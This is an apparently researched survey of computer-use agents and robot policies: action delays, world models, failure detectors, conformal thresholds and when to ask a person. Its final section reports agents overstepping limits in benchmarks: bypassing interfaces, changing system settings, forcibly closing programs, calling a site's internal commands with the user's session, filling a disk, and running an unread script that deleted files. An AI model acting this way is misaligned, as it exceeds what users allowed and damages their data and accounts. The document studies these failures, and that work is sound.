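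The two approaches can therefore complement each other. The user's constraints are short and must stay exact, so it makes sense to store them word for word where compaction can't alter them. A list of finished and unfinished items is also short, and it prevents repeated work. The full record of screenshots can stay on disk for the agent to search if a detail later matters. Stored facts can still go out of date, so an agent also has to check for changes before it acts on what it remembers. In the purchase-order task, an accurate note of the original budget would have led the agent to approve the wrong orders until it read the new message.

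## The delay between observing and acting

An observation is already slightly old when a model acts on it. After a robot's camera takes an image, the scene may change before the model finishes computing and the arm moves. A computer-use agent has the same problem between the screenshot and the click, but the delay is usually several seconds rather than a fraction of a second.

### Counting the delay in control steps

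Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, define a robot's inference delay as

d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋

Here δ is the time the model needs to produce an action chunk, Δt is the length of one control step, and the brackets mean rounding down. At 50 control steps a second, each step lasts 20 milliseconds. If the model takes 100 milliseconds, five steps pass between the image and the new chunk. The chunk's first five movements are useless because they were meant for steps that have already passed. In that time, a hand moving at 30 centimetres a second travels three centimetres.

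Real delays are often longer. Black and colleagues measured a total delay of 139 milliseconds on a mobile robot, of which the model took 97 and the network 21. They cite a speed-optimised version of OpenVLA that still needed 321 milliseconds, or 16 steps. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) does not count image capture time as part of the delay, so the image may be older than delays measured this way suggest.

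### Stopping to think, or computing while moving

Many robots stop while the model computes. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, a robot that executes a chunk of 25 movements and then waits for the next one stands still for a sixth of the time. The pauses also change how the robot moves, which creates a distribution shift because the demonstrations didn't contain them.

The robot can avoid pausing if the model starts computing the next chunk five steps before the robot needs it. But the model then plans from an image taken before those five steps, and its new plan may not fit the movement the robot is already making. Suppose the old chunk takes the hand above an obstacle and the new one takes it below. Switching between them makes the arm jerk, and averaging them can send it into the obstacle.

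### Real-time chunking

Real-time chunking, the method that Black and colleagues developed, makes the new chunk continue the old one. They tested it on π0.5, which predicts 50 movements at a time, or one second of motion. With a delay of five steps, it works as follows:

1. After the robot has executed 25 movements, the model starts computing a new chunk from the latest image. The robot continues with the old chunk.
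2. The program estimates the delay from the longest of the last ten delays. Here it expects five steps, so it fixes the first five movements of the new chunk to those the robot will already have made.
3. The old chunk also contains plans for the following 20 movements. The new chunk should stay close to these at first but can depart from them more and more.
4. The model generates the last 25 movements freely, since the old chunk doesn't reach that far.
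5. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready, starting with the sixth movement.

A weight W controls how closely each movement must match the old chunk. It is 1 for the fixed movements and 0 for the last 25. In between, for movement i (counting from 0), it is

Wᵢ = cᵢ × (exp(cᵢ) − 1)/(e − 1), where cᵢ = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1)

H is the number of movements in a chunk (50), and s is the number the robot executes between one computation and the next (25). The weight is 0.88 for the first adjustable movement, 0.17 halfway through and almost zero at the end, so the robot briefly keeps to its current path but can still change course in response to the new image.

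The program applies these weights at each pass of flow matching. It estimates the finished chunk as A_τ + (1 − τ)v, where A_τ is the partly finished chunk, τ is the progress from noise (0) to movement (1), and v is the direction the model predicts. It multiplies the difference between this estimate and the old chunk by W and corrects the direction with the result. Black and colleagues had to limit these corrections because large ones made the movements diverge when there were only five passes. The method needs no retraining, but it works only with models that use diffusion or flow matching.

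### Success and speed under added delay

Black and colleagues first tested the method on 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching or balancing. They used delays of up to four steps and ran 2,048 attempts for each setting. Real-time chunking handled delay best, and its lead grew as the delay increased. Averaging overlapping chunks performed poorly even without delay.

The team then used a two-armed robot for six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. The normal delay was about six steps, and they added 100 or 200 milliseconds to simulate a larger model or a distant server. They ran ten trials of each method for each task and delay, and the 480 trials took 28 hours of robot time.

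| Method | Normal delay (about 6 steps) | 100 ms added (about 11 steps) | 200 ms added (about 16 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time chunking | Highest throughput, but not significantly | Highest, no slowdown | Highest, no slowdown |
| Stopping to think | Lower | Lower still | Lowest |
| Averaging chunks | Ran, with lower throughput | Protective stop | Protective stop |

Throughput here is the share of a task completed divided by the time taken. Real-time chunking had the highest throughput at both added delays, and its lead was statistically significant. Averaging made the arms oscillate so strongly that it triggered the robot's protective stop.

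The robot completed tasks faster with real-time chunking than when it paused to compute its next actions, even with the pauses subtracted, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. On most tasks the robot could retry until time ran out, and the two methods often reached similar final scores. But real-time chunking did clearly better on bed-making and on lighting the candle, the one task without retries. With ten trials per condition, the results for individual tasks are less certain than the combined ones.

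The method removes the pauses, but the robot can still be slow to react. If a cup slips just after the camera takes an image, the model won't use a new image for another 25 steps, and the robot won't respond until five steps after that. This delay is 0.6 seconds, compared with 0.7 for a robot that pauses while the model computes. Starting a new computation every five steps would reduce the longest delay to 0.2 seconds. In simulation, more frequent updates consistently improved real-time chunking, but they require the model to compute continuously.

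The corrections also raise the model's own computation time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. The later *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) trains the model to continue from the movements that will have run by the time the new chunk is ready. This should remove the need to correct each pass, but the model no longer takes the rest of the old chunk into account.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

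Developers can also split the model in two. A large planner interprets the scene and the instruction a few times a second or less, while a small controller generates movements much more often. Black and colleagues cite Gemini Robotics and GR00T N1 as examples. The controller has to stay small to be fast, and it needs its own training. The split can be combined with real-time chunking, which addresses a different part of the problem.

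The controller may then follow an outdated plan precisely. Suppose the planner takes 0.3 seconds and delivers a new target every half second. The controller's target is always based on an observation between 0.3 and 0.8 seconds old. If someone slides the cup across the table at 20 centimetres a second, the target is 6 to 16 centimetres from the cup.

A controller with its own camera images can follow the cup, but a small model may confuse it with another one nearby. The planner can also change the plan during a movement, for example by choosing a different cup while the gripper is closing on the first. It may also leave out information the controller needs. If it sends the position of the sink but not the user's request to keep the cup upright, the controller can reach the sink and spill the coffee.

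### When the screen changes before the click

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the delay between screenshot and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on a desktop computer, using ten tasks from OSWorld. The delay averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds. Ten tasks with one model give only a rough average, but even the shortest delay leaves plenty of time for a dialog to appear.

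Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. The agent checks the screen in the screenshot and uses what it learned when it clicks. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the resulting error as

target(a, s_check) ≠ target(a, s_use)

If the state s changes after the agent observes it, the same action a can apply to a different element or value. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement can load over the place where an agent is about to click, and the click opens the advertiser's page. A malicious page could time such a change deliberately. Chen and colleagues note that mouse and keyboard actions are particularly vulnerable to these changes because they depend on stable timing as well as accurate positions.

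Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. The layout changed in five cases, the information changed in seven, and something expired in two. Seven agents failed every layout case. The other three failed none, because they select an element in the page's code instead of a position on the screen. If the element moves, the click follows it, and if it disappears, the click usually fails harmlessly. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of noisy screens, clicking by coordinates tended to work better when changes were purely visual, so neither approach is always safer.

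An agent could select the right element and still make an error if the element's meaning changed before the agent acted. In one case, the agent had to buy a ticket only if it cost 600 dollars or less, but the price rose from 500 to 700 dollars while the agent was deciding, so it should no longer have pressed "Buy". All ten agents failed every case of this type, as well as the cases in which a login code or a CAPTCHA expired. The researchers timed the changes on the constructed pages to happen between the agent's observation and its action, so these results don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

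### Checking again before the click

An agent can't freeze a web page while its model computes the next action, but a program can check whether the page has changed. Jiang and colleagues' program records changes to the page's structure, text and layout during that time. It checks the record just before the click, and if anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

They added this check to one agent that had failed all 14 cases and ran each case ten times. The error no longer occurred in any of the runs. Prompting the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per action and left about 0.13 seconds before the click, whereas planning might take roughly ten seconds.

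Blocking a wrong action doesn't ensure that the agent completes the task. If a login code expires, the program can stop the agent from submitting it, but the agent may be just as late with the next one. Harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also interrupt the agent. And the check can't detect a price that has changed on the server but not yet on the page. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent attach a condition to its action, so that the browser clicks only if the condition still holds. For purchases, the shop's server would also have to enforce a price limit.

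Xu's check works on any desktop program. It takes a new screenshot, compares it with the old one, first around the planned click and then across the whole screen, and looks for suspicious new windows. This takes less than 0.1 seconds. In tests, it stopped all 180 actions when another program had visibly changed the screen. When the change was not visible, it stopped only one of 45 actions, and did so by accident.

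The program raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. The trials also ran on a desktop with little background activity. The program cancels an action if more than 0.2% of the screen outside the click area changes. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, that is the area of a square about 64 pixels wide, so a small video or animated advertisement could block the agent repeatedly.

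### A target that never stops moving

Six of the 108 tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* involve what the paper calls streaming interaction, in which the screen keeps changing between observation and action. In a travel-booking task, a promotional pop-up moves around the page. The agent correctly locates the close button in the screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time the agent clicks. People close it easily because they can see it move and adjust their hand.

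Checking the screen again before each click would not help an agent close a moving pop-up, because the pop-up would have moved every time and the program would keep cancelling the click. If the close button were 16 pixels wide and moved at 50 pixels a second, a click aimed at its centre would have to arrive within about 0.16 seconds of the observation. An agent with a delay of 6.5 seconds would miss by more than 300 pixels. It would have to predict the button's path, close the pop-up with a keyboard shortcut, or select the button through the page's code.

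### Whether models can judge elapsed time

An agent could plan around its own delay if it knew how long its actions take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models to estimate how long they would take on 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising text. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models tended to underestimate, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times.

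The models' estimates of how long a task took were not much more accurate after they had finished it. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken eight seconds. In six longer tasks that involved tools, estimates made beforehand were wrong by a factor of five to ten, and GPT-4o afterwards estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes.

Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 pairs, the task that seemed harder was quicker, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only two of them. This suggests GPT-5 judged time by apparent difficulty, but the result could partly be chance because the test covered only 11 such pairs and four models.

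These errors are understandable, because a language model receives no signal of passing time while it generates text, and the same model runs at different speeds on different hardware. Garikaparthi argues that adding external timestamps won't be enough, but the experiments didn't test this or include deadlines. The newest commercial model among the four tested was GPT-5. Jiang and colleagues' agents did miss deadlines for codes and CAPTCHAs, but they may have been too slow to meet them regardless of how well they judged the time.

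For now, it makes sense for the surrounding program to track time. It can measure how long recent actions took and give the agent the time remaining. If a login code lasts 30 seconds and each round takes 6.5 seconds, the agent can complete at most four rounds before the code expires, so it should open the login form before requesting the code.

### When waiting is safe

Most software waits for user input, so an agent that is unsure whether a page has changed can usually hold off on clicking and take another screenshot, which adds a few seconds. Auctions, expiring codes and changing prices are exceptions, but even then the delay often leads to a missed opportunity rather than damage.

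Whether a robot can pause safely depends on how it moves and what it is doing. The arms in Black and colleagues' physical tests followed position commands, so they could hold still while the model computed. Their simulated tasks used forces instead, so the robot could not hold its position. A walking robot may fall if its controller stops, and an arm that pauses while pouring coffee will overfill the cup. Stopping safely can require another movement first, such as tilting the pot back.

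## Predicting, checking and correcting actions

A pause or a safe stop helps only if the system has some sign that an action is wrong. To find one, it can predict the result before acting, estimate during a movement whether the attempt will fail, or check afterwards what changed.

### Trying out actions in a world model

A world model predicts the next state of a screen or scene from the current state s and a proposed action a. An agent can use one to compare several actions before it carries any of them out:

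1. The agent proposes a few candidate actions, such as clicks on three different buttons.
2. The world model f predicts the screen that would follow each one.
3. A scoring model S judges which predicted screen brings the user's goal g closest.
4. The program carries out the action with the highest score:

a* = argmaxₖ S(s, g, aₖ, f(s, aₖ))

*Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts how an action will change the screen in Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint. A vision-language model first describes the change in words, and an image-editing model then redraws the screenshot to match. Most of a screen stays the same after a click, so the description lets the system concentrate on the part that changes. In one task, an agent had to add a password to an Excel workbook and was considering several clicks. The predicted screens showed that clicking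 "Protect Workbook" led towards the goal and the other clicks did not.

The table gives the task scores of four agents with and without the predictions.

| Agent | No world model | Predicted image | Predicted image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0% | 41.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.6% | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.2% | 40.7% | 36.5% |

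The images helped every agent, but only by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Guan and colleagues report gains of 4% for GPT-4o and 8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but these are relative. When the agents also received the written description, all four did worse than with the image alone, and two did worse than with no world model. Guan and colleagues suggest that the text and the image sometimes contradicted each other, or that the errors in both added up.

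*Code2World* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) predicts the next phone screen by writing web code for it and rendering that code, which keeps text legible and the layout orderly. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on a live simulated phone, the model raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 41.4% to 50.9%, or about 11 more tasks. With an untrained model as the simulator, the gain was only 1.2 points, so the quality of the predictions mattered. On single steps from recorded phone sessions, Code2World raised the success of two other agents by only 1.2 and 1.3 points. One possible reason for the larger gain on live tasks is that avoiding one wrong action can save a whole task. *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (Koh, Han and colleagues, 2026) also predicts phone screens as code, and likewise found that better predictions led to better choices by the agent.

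A screen model can't reliably predict outcomes that depend on information it lacks. For example, it may predict a confirmation page for a payment that the bank's server would decline. Zheng and colleagues warn that a wrong prediction could make a harmful action look safe. *R-WoM* (2025) tries to reduce guesswork by giving a text-based world model tutorials for the software, but tutorials don't include information such as the balance of a user's account.

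### Predicting video and movement together

In robotics, one network can predict the scene and the movement at once. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents DreamZero, an Nvidia model with 14 billion parameters, built on a video generator. From the camera images and an instruction, DreamZero generates a short video of what should happen next, along with the movements that would produce it. It generates one future and carries it out, whereas the screen agents compare several.

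DreamZero was trained on about 500 hours of varied robot recordings. Two VLAs, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, were trained on the same recordings after learning from thousands of hours of other robot data. In unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects, DreamZero completed 62.2% of the steps in tasks it had trained on, while the better VLA completed 27.4%. On ten tasks DreamZero had not trained on, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%.

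These figures include credit for partial progress. On a second robot, DreamZero fully completed 9 of 40 attempts at new tasks, compared with 5 for GR00T N1.6 and 3 for π0.5. When the team trained each model further on a single task, DreamZero was clearly better at packing fruit but about equal at folding shirts and clearing tables.

Most of DreamZero's failures began in the video it predicted. If the video showed the hand closing beside a cup, the arm did the same. In principle, a program could therefore check the video and reject a bad plan before the arm moves. The check would have to be quick, because each block of movements lasts 1.6 seconds and the fastest version of DreamZero computes one in about 0.15 seconds.

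### How prediction errors grow

A model that predicts several steps ahead has to use its own predictions as the starting point for later ones. Suppose each prediction adds an error e, and each step multiplies any earlier error by L. After H steps the total error is

e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

If each predicted step multiplies the existing error by L and adds one millimetre, then with L at 1 the total error is 10 millimetres after ten steps and 20 after twenty. With L at 1.1, it is about 16 millimetres after ten steps and 57 after twenty. On a screen, a predicted step is more often either completely right or completely wrong, and the chance that the whole sequence is correct shrinks with every step, as it does for an agent's own actions.

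*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends reporting error for each number of steps a model predicts ahead, since a single average hides how the error grows. The two screen models largely avoid this growth by predicting only one step ahead before each choice. But they can miss a consequence that appears only several steps later, such as a final total that is wrong because the currency was wrong.

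After each block of movements, DreamZero replaces the generated video in the model's memory with what the camera recorded, so an error in one predicted video doesn't carry over into the next. The physical result of the error remains, however. If the robot's hand has knocked over a cup, the model has to plan its next movements from that state.

### When a convincing picture doesn't help

A predicted video can look realistic and still show the wrong result for the proposed action. If a model shows a gripper lifting a cup even when its fingers would have missed it, every candidate action looks successful, and the predictions can't help choose between them. Liang and colleagues make the same point about predictions that don't distinguish feasible actions from infeasible ones.

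*World-in-World* (2025) tested world models by whether they helped an agent complete tasks, and found that how accurately their predictions followed the proposed actions mattered more than how good the predictions looked. Further training on recorded actions and their results also helped more than switching to a better video generator. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial video generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 produced the best-looking video, but the meaning of videos from visually strong models tended to drift as the videos went on.

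When Zheng and colleagues trained Code2World with a reward only for matching the appearance of the real next screen, its score for placing elements correctly rose from 58.7 to 65.4, but its score for whether the change followed from the action stayed at about 79. A reward for the right change raised the second score to 88.2, and both rewards together raised it to 94.3. A vision-language model both supplied the rewards and graded the results, so these scores may be somewhat inflated.

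Ye and colleagues found that better video led directly to better robot control. This result is compatible with that of *World-in-World*, though the two seem to disagree. DreamZero learns its video and movements together from robot recordings, so its videos improve in the respect that *World-in-World* found important.

World models trained mostly on successful attempts also tend to overestimate how often a robot will succeed. *ProWorld* (2026) compared robots' success rates inside a world model with their success rates in reality. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, the correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two rival models. The line fitted to these results implies that a policy with a real success rate of 10% would score about 19% in the simulation, down from about 26% before the training data included recordings of failures. Twelve combinations is a small sample, and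 predicting an average success rate is easier than predicting whether the next grasp will hold.

### Seeing what an action changed

After an action, the agent has to compare the new screen with the old one and decide whether the right thing happened. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested this skill separately in eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, using 2,013 examples from recordings of people doing office work on Linux.

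In 1,550 of the examples, a model saw one screenshot from before an action and one from after, and had to work out what the person had done. The models recognised clicks very well, with a best F1 score of 0.96, but the best score for drags was about 0.76. (F1 combines the share of clicks or drags a model found with the share of its "click" or "drag" answers that were right.) For keyboard commands, the best model named the exact keys in only 46.4% of cases. Some of these commands barely change the screen. For example, saving a file may change a single character in the title bar.

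The other 463 examples each contained three shuffled screenshots, which the model had to put in order. In 105 of them, one screenshot came from a different recording and the model had to reject it. The best model correctly ordered 65.1% of the sets without an unrelated screenshot. Opus 4.8 identified the unrelated screenshot in 97.1% of cases but gave a completely correct answer in only 51.4%. When it identified the unrelated screenshot, it ordered the other two correctly about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Two other models often returned the screenshots in the order given, which accounted for 38% to 46% of their errors.

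Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in *EvoGUI*, using 3,000 examples from websites. In one test, the model must pick the screen that followed an action. The best of the 28 model configurations they tested scored 60.4 on their scale. Larger models and models specialised in operating software were not reliably better.

The same models complete most tasks on the original OSWorld, so these weaknesses evidently don't stop them from doing short tasks. The tests withhold information that a working agent has, namely which action it sent and the order in which it took its screenshots. But a working agent does have to detect when an action has had no effect, and the agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times failed to do so.

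A simple way to enforce this check is to have the agent state the expected effect before it acts, such as "the amount field shows 42.00". The program then compares this statement with the next screenshot and lets the agent continue only if they match. For robots, Liang and colleagues propose that a model state what it expects to happen, how long that should take, how uncertain it is and under what conditions the prediction holds. A separate checker can then test the prediction instead of asking the model whether it succeeded. The auditor that Ma and colleagues used on long computer tasks did this for subtasks.

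If an action causes a change the agent can't see, as when a server saves a claim, the agent has to check for it elsewhere, for instance in the list of submitted claims.

### Signs of failure during a movement

Checking a robot's work only at the end can be too late to prevent a failure, such as a dropped cup. A failure detector runs alongside the policy and computes a score at each decision, so the robot can stop if the score rises above a threshold. Detectors can compute this score in several ways.

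One method is to have the policy generate several movements from the same image and measure how much they differ. If the policy uses flow matching, this only requires starting from different random noise each time. The score is the variance of the movements, averaged over the steps in the block and the directions of movement.

Samples can disagree when there is no danger, as when they pass a bottle on different sides and both paths are fine. Agreement can be worse, because all the samples may be wrong in the same way. If a policy has memorised where the cup usually stands, every sample may go to that spot after someone has moved the cup.

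Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore change the model instead of the noise. They make small random changes to some of the network's weights, which gives four slightly different copies, and measure how far the copies and the original disagree when all five start from the same noise. The idea follows from a standard way of splitting the variance of an action a, where θ stands for the weights:

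Var(a) = E[Var(a | θ)] + Var(E[a | θ])

The first term is the variation in actions that remains when the weights are fixed, such as whether the action goes left or right of the bottle. The second is the variation between models that would fit the training data about equally well, which should be large where the data contain little information about what to do. Random changes to one trained network only approximate the second term, so experiments are needed to test whether the approximation predicts failure.

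A detector can also read the policy's internal features, the lists of numbers that the network computes before it produces a movement. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small detector on these features, from both successful and failed attempts, to estimate the likelihood that the current attempt will fail. *SAFE* tests the detector with OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on tasks it was not trained on, and concludes that the features contain general signs of success and failure. Collecting the failed attempts for training is expensive and sometimes dangerous on a real robot. Simpler detectors learn only from successes and measure how unfamiliar the current features are.

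### Choosing a threshold

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past runs in a way that limits false alarms. The developer records n successful runs and notes the highest score in each. If false alarms should occur in at most a share α of successful runs, the threshold is the k-th smallest of those scores, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose there are 19 successful runs and the limit is 10%. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is the second highest. If the robot makes another successful run under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It sets off the alarm only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

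The coverage guarantee is that the score of a new successful run stays at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. It holds for any kind of score, even a poor one. It assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the new run and the calibration runs could equally well have come in any order. If the developer calibrated with a green cup and the owner uses a black one, the assumption no longer holds.

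The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, so a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. The limit on false alarms applies to the average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, so one unlucky set can produce a false alarm rate above α.

### How many failures the alarms catch

Lee and Har calibrated five detectors on 50 successful runs from each of LIBERO's four suites, with a 5% limit on false alarms. They then ran π0.5 on 6,000 LIBERO-PRO attempts with changed positions, surroundings or object appearance. They also tested the detectors on a real robot arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box but was given a black cup. The arm succeeded in 30 of 50 attempts.

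Discrimination is the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that set off the alarm and the share of successes that did not. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 on both measures.

| Signal | Discrimination, simulation | Balanced accuracy, simulation | Discrimination, real arm | Balanced accuracy, real arm |
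|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from familiar features (PCA-KMeans) | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Unfamiliar features (RND) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Spread of sampled hand positions (ACE) | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Variance of sampled movements | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Disagreement between perturbed models | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Perturbing the weights worked best on average in simulation, and it separated failures from successes better than the variance of samples did in all 12 sets of tests. But the spread of sampled hand positions did better than perturbation in six of the 12. On the real arm, the best detector was RND, one of the two that measure how unfamiliar features are, though it was among the weakest in simulation. Lee and Har think this is because novelty is a better sign of failure when a robot has only one task. With only 20 failures, the ranking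 could also be partly due to chance.

The hardest case was the Object suite with the objects moved, where π0.5 succeeded in only 21% of attempts. The variance of samples scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, as would be expected if the policy consistently reached for the old position. Perturbation scored 0.64, which is still weak.

A balanced accuracy of 0.76 means that the alarm went off 52 percentage points more often in failed runs than in successful ones. A detector with this score could, for example, catch 76% of failures and interrupt 24% of successes. If a robot failed in ten of 100 runs, that detector would catch about eight failures and stop about 22 successful runs, so about three in four alarms would be false. The 5% limit would not have prevented this, because it applied to the original conditions.

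In simulation, the perturbation detector raised its first alarm on average 56% of the way through a failed run, and the variance of samples gave its first alarm at 49%. If an attempt lasts 15 seconds, that leaves about seven seconds to react. These averages include only failures that the detector caught and leave out the sets of tests in which it worked badly. In one failed run, the robot picked up the bowl correctly and then put it where the plate used to be. The alarm came before the robot put the bowl down, early enough to have prevented the mistake.

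Perturbation needs tuning but no extra training. The best strength was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm, where 0.3 made the detector worse than guessing. Lee and Har chose the setting for the arm using ten recorded failures. The method also runs five versions of the model instead of one, although two worked nearly as well in simulation. They computed all the real-arm scores from recordings, so the detector never stopped the robot while it was running.

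*SAFECAST* (2026) extends SAFE to changed conditions and uses a threshold that varies during a run. A varying threshold suits tasks in which the score normally rises at a particular moment, such as during a grasp. Lee and Har kept their threshold constant because a robot in unfamiliar conditions may reach the grasp earlier or later than it did in calibration.

### Retrying, undoing and replanning

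An alarm is useful only if the system can respond with a better action. Retrying makes sense if the first attempt had no effect and a second would do no harm, as when a page fails to load. An agent that clicks "Submit" again on a slow page may file the same expense claim twice, so it should first check whether the claim has already been filed.

A retry also won't help if the cause of the failure is still present. The robot that put the bowl in the plate's old position would probably do so again, because it would be running the same policy on much the same scene. It needs a new approach, such as a marked target, a different policy or help from a person.

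Guan and colleagues point out that undo in software is limited and depends on the context. A robot can reverse a movement only by making another movement, which can also fail.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* proposes measuring recovery by how often it succeeds, how much earlier progress it preserves, how many extra actions and how much time it takes, and whether the system breaks safety rules while recovering. These measurements would help because computer-use agents spend little of their effort on repair. An agent that restarts a two-hour claim after every error may eventually recover from all of them but take too long to be useful.

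### Asking a person

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1. The developer sets a confidence threshold using calibration tasks for which the right action is known. They compute one minus the model's confidence in the right action for each task, and call the k-th smallest of these values q. In a new task, the robot keeps every action whose confidence is at least 1 − q. It carries out the action if only one remains, and asks for help if several do.

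Suppose q is 0.7, so the robot keeps actions with a confidence of at least 0.3. Someone says "put the cup in the sink", and there are two cups on the table. If the model gives 0.48 to the blue cup and 0.41 to the white one, both remain and the robot asks the person which one they mean. If the model gives 0.90 to the blue cup, the robot picks that cup up without asking.

The remaining actions include the right one with probability at least 1 − α, as long as new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. A smaller α makes q larger, so more actions remain and the robot asks more often. For the same α, the robot asks fewer questions if its language model distinguishes well between right and wrong actions.

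Current computer-use agents often continue when they should stop or ask. Pillai and colleagues cite BLIND-ACT, a test with 90 tasks based on OSWorld, in which agents continued in 60% to 90% of ambiguous, unsafe or infeasible conditions. That figure combines three problems, so it doesn't measure how often agents guess when a request is unclear. But it is consistent with OSWorld 2.0's visa task, in which weaker agents submitted incomplete applications.

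### What interruptions cost

Every question takes up somebody's time. If an interruption causes a loss of c and an error causes a loss of L, and asking prevents the error, the system should ask when the probability of an error is greater than c/L. If answering takes one minute and repairing an error takes ten, it should ask when that probability is above 10%.

The same reasoning applies to the failure detector. With ten failures in 100 runs, it raised about 29 alarms and caught about eight failures, which is nearly four interruptions per failure caught. If each interruption takes one minute and every true alarm prevents a failure, the detector saves time when a failure would waste more than about four minutes. If the robot improves and fails only once in 100 runs, the same detector raises about 25 alarms and catches 0.76 failures on average, or about 32 interruptions per failure caught. A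 detector that is worthwhile for an unreliable robot can therefore stop being worthwhile as the robot improves, unless the detector improves too.

An agent can often find missing information itself, for instance by reloading a page or looking up the policy for taxi fares. It should save its questions for what only the user knows, such as which of two cups they meant.

The threshold c/L is very low when an error would do great harm. If a wrong payment is as bad as 1,000 interruptions, the agent should ask whenever the probability of an error is above 0.1%. Conformal prediction needs at least 999 calibration tasks to set a limit that strict, because with fewer, k would be larger than n. Few developers will have that many example payments with known right answers, so it is simpler to ask before every payment.

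## Safety when the model operates software

An agent that asks for confirmation before every payment can still do damage in steps it doesn't check, such as uploading a folder or closing a program. The harm can come from careless work on an honest request, from text that a stranger has written to look like an instruction, or from a mistaken belief about what the agent is connected to.

### Careless work on ordinary tasks

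*OSWORLD 2.0* includes hidden checks in some of its tasks for side effects that don't affect the score. The checks cover leaked passwords and keys, excessive disk use, damaged user files, processes left running and weakened security settings.

In one of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload the code to GitLab. It opened a file of login credentials and dismissed them as irrelevant. It then read a program that contained a secret key for an outside service, but used what it read only to work out how the program ran. More than 300 steps later, it confirmed that the program was in the uploaded repository and finished with full marks. The designers had planted a fake key, but a real one would have been exposed to anyone who could read the repository. In another task, an agent saw that the disk had about 398 megabytes left and downloaded 372 megabytes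 of audio anyway, which filled the disk.

These cases don't show how common such side effects are, but XLANG Lab counted how often agents got around obstacles by unusual means. Of the 108 tasks, GPT-5.5 extracted hidden application data in 16 and Opus 4.7 in 14. GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 tasks and Opus 4.7 in 45. Most of Opus 4.7's bypasses involved changing system settings. Each model also forcibly closed programs in about a tenth of the tasks.

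Some shortcuts are harmless, such as reading a page's underlying data to reach a legitimate goal faster, but others can skip limits that the interface enforces. In the hotel-booking task with the moving pop-up, the user wanted the agent to choose a room and leave the personal details to them. GPT-5.5 searched the website's code for internal commands and called them with the user's logged-in session. It stopped at the right page and got full marks, but calling internal commands may bypass the confirmation page that normally comes before a purchase.

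*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) introduced BLIND-ACT, the 90-task test in which agents often continued when they should have stopped or asked. The test measures "blind goal-directedness", the tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible. The table shows how often nine models intended to do the undesirable thing and how often they fully carried it out.

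| What the agent should notice | Example | Intended | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful context | Post a text file as a comment, when the file contains a threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Missing details | Run "the script" that tidies a folder, when there are two scripts | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| A contradictory or impossible goal | Protect confidential files by giving everyone full access | 87.4% | 28.9% |
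| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

In the script example, agents often guessed from the file names, ran one script without reading it and deleted all the files.

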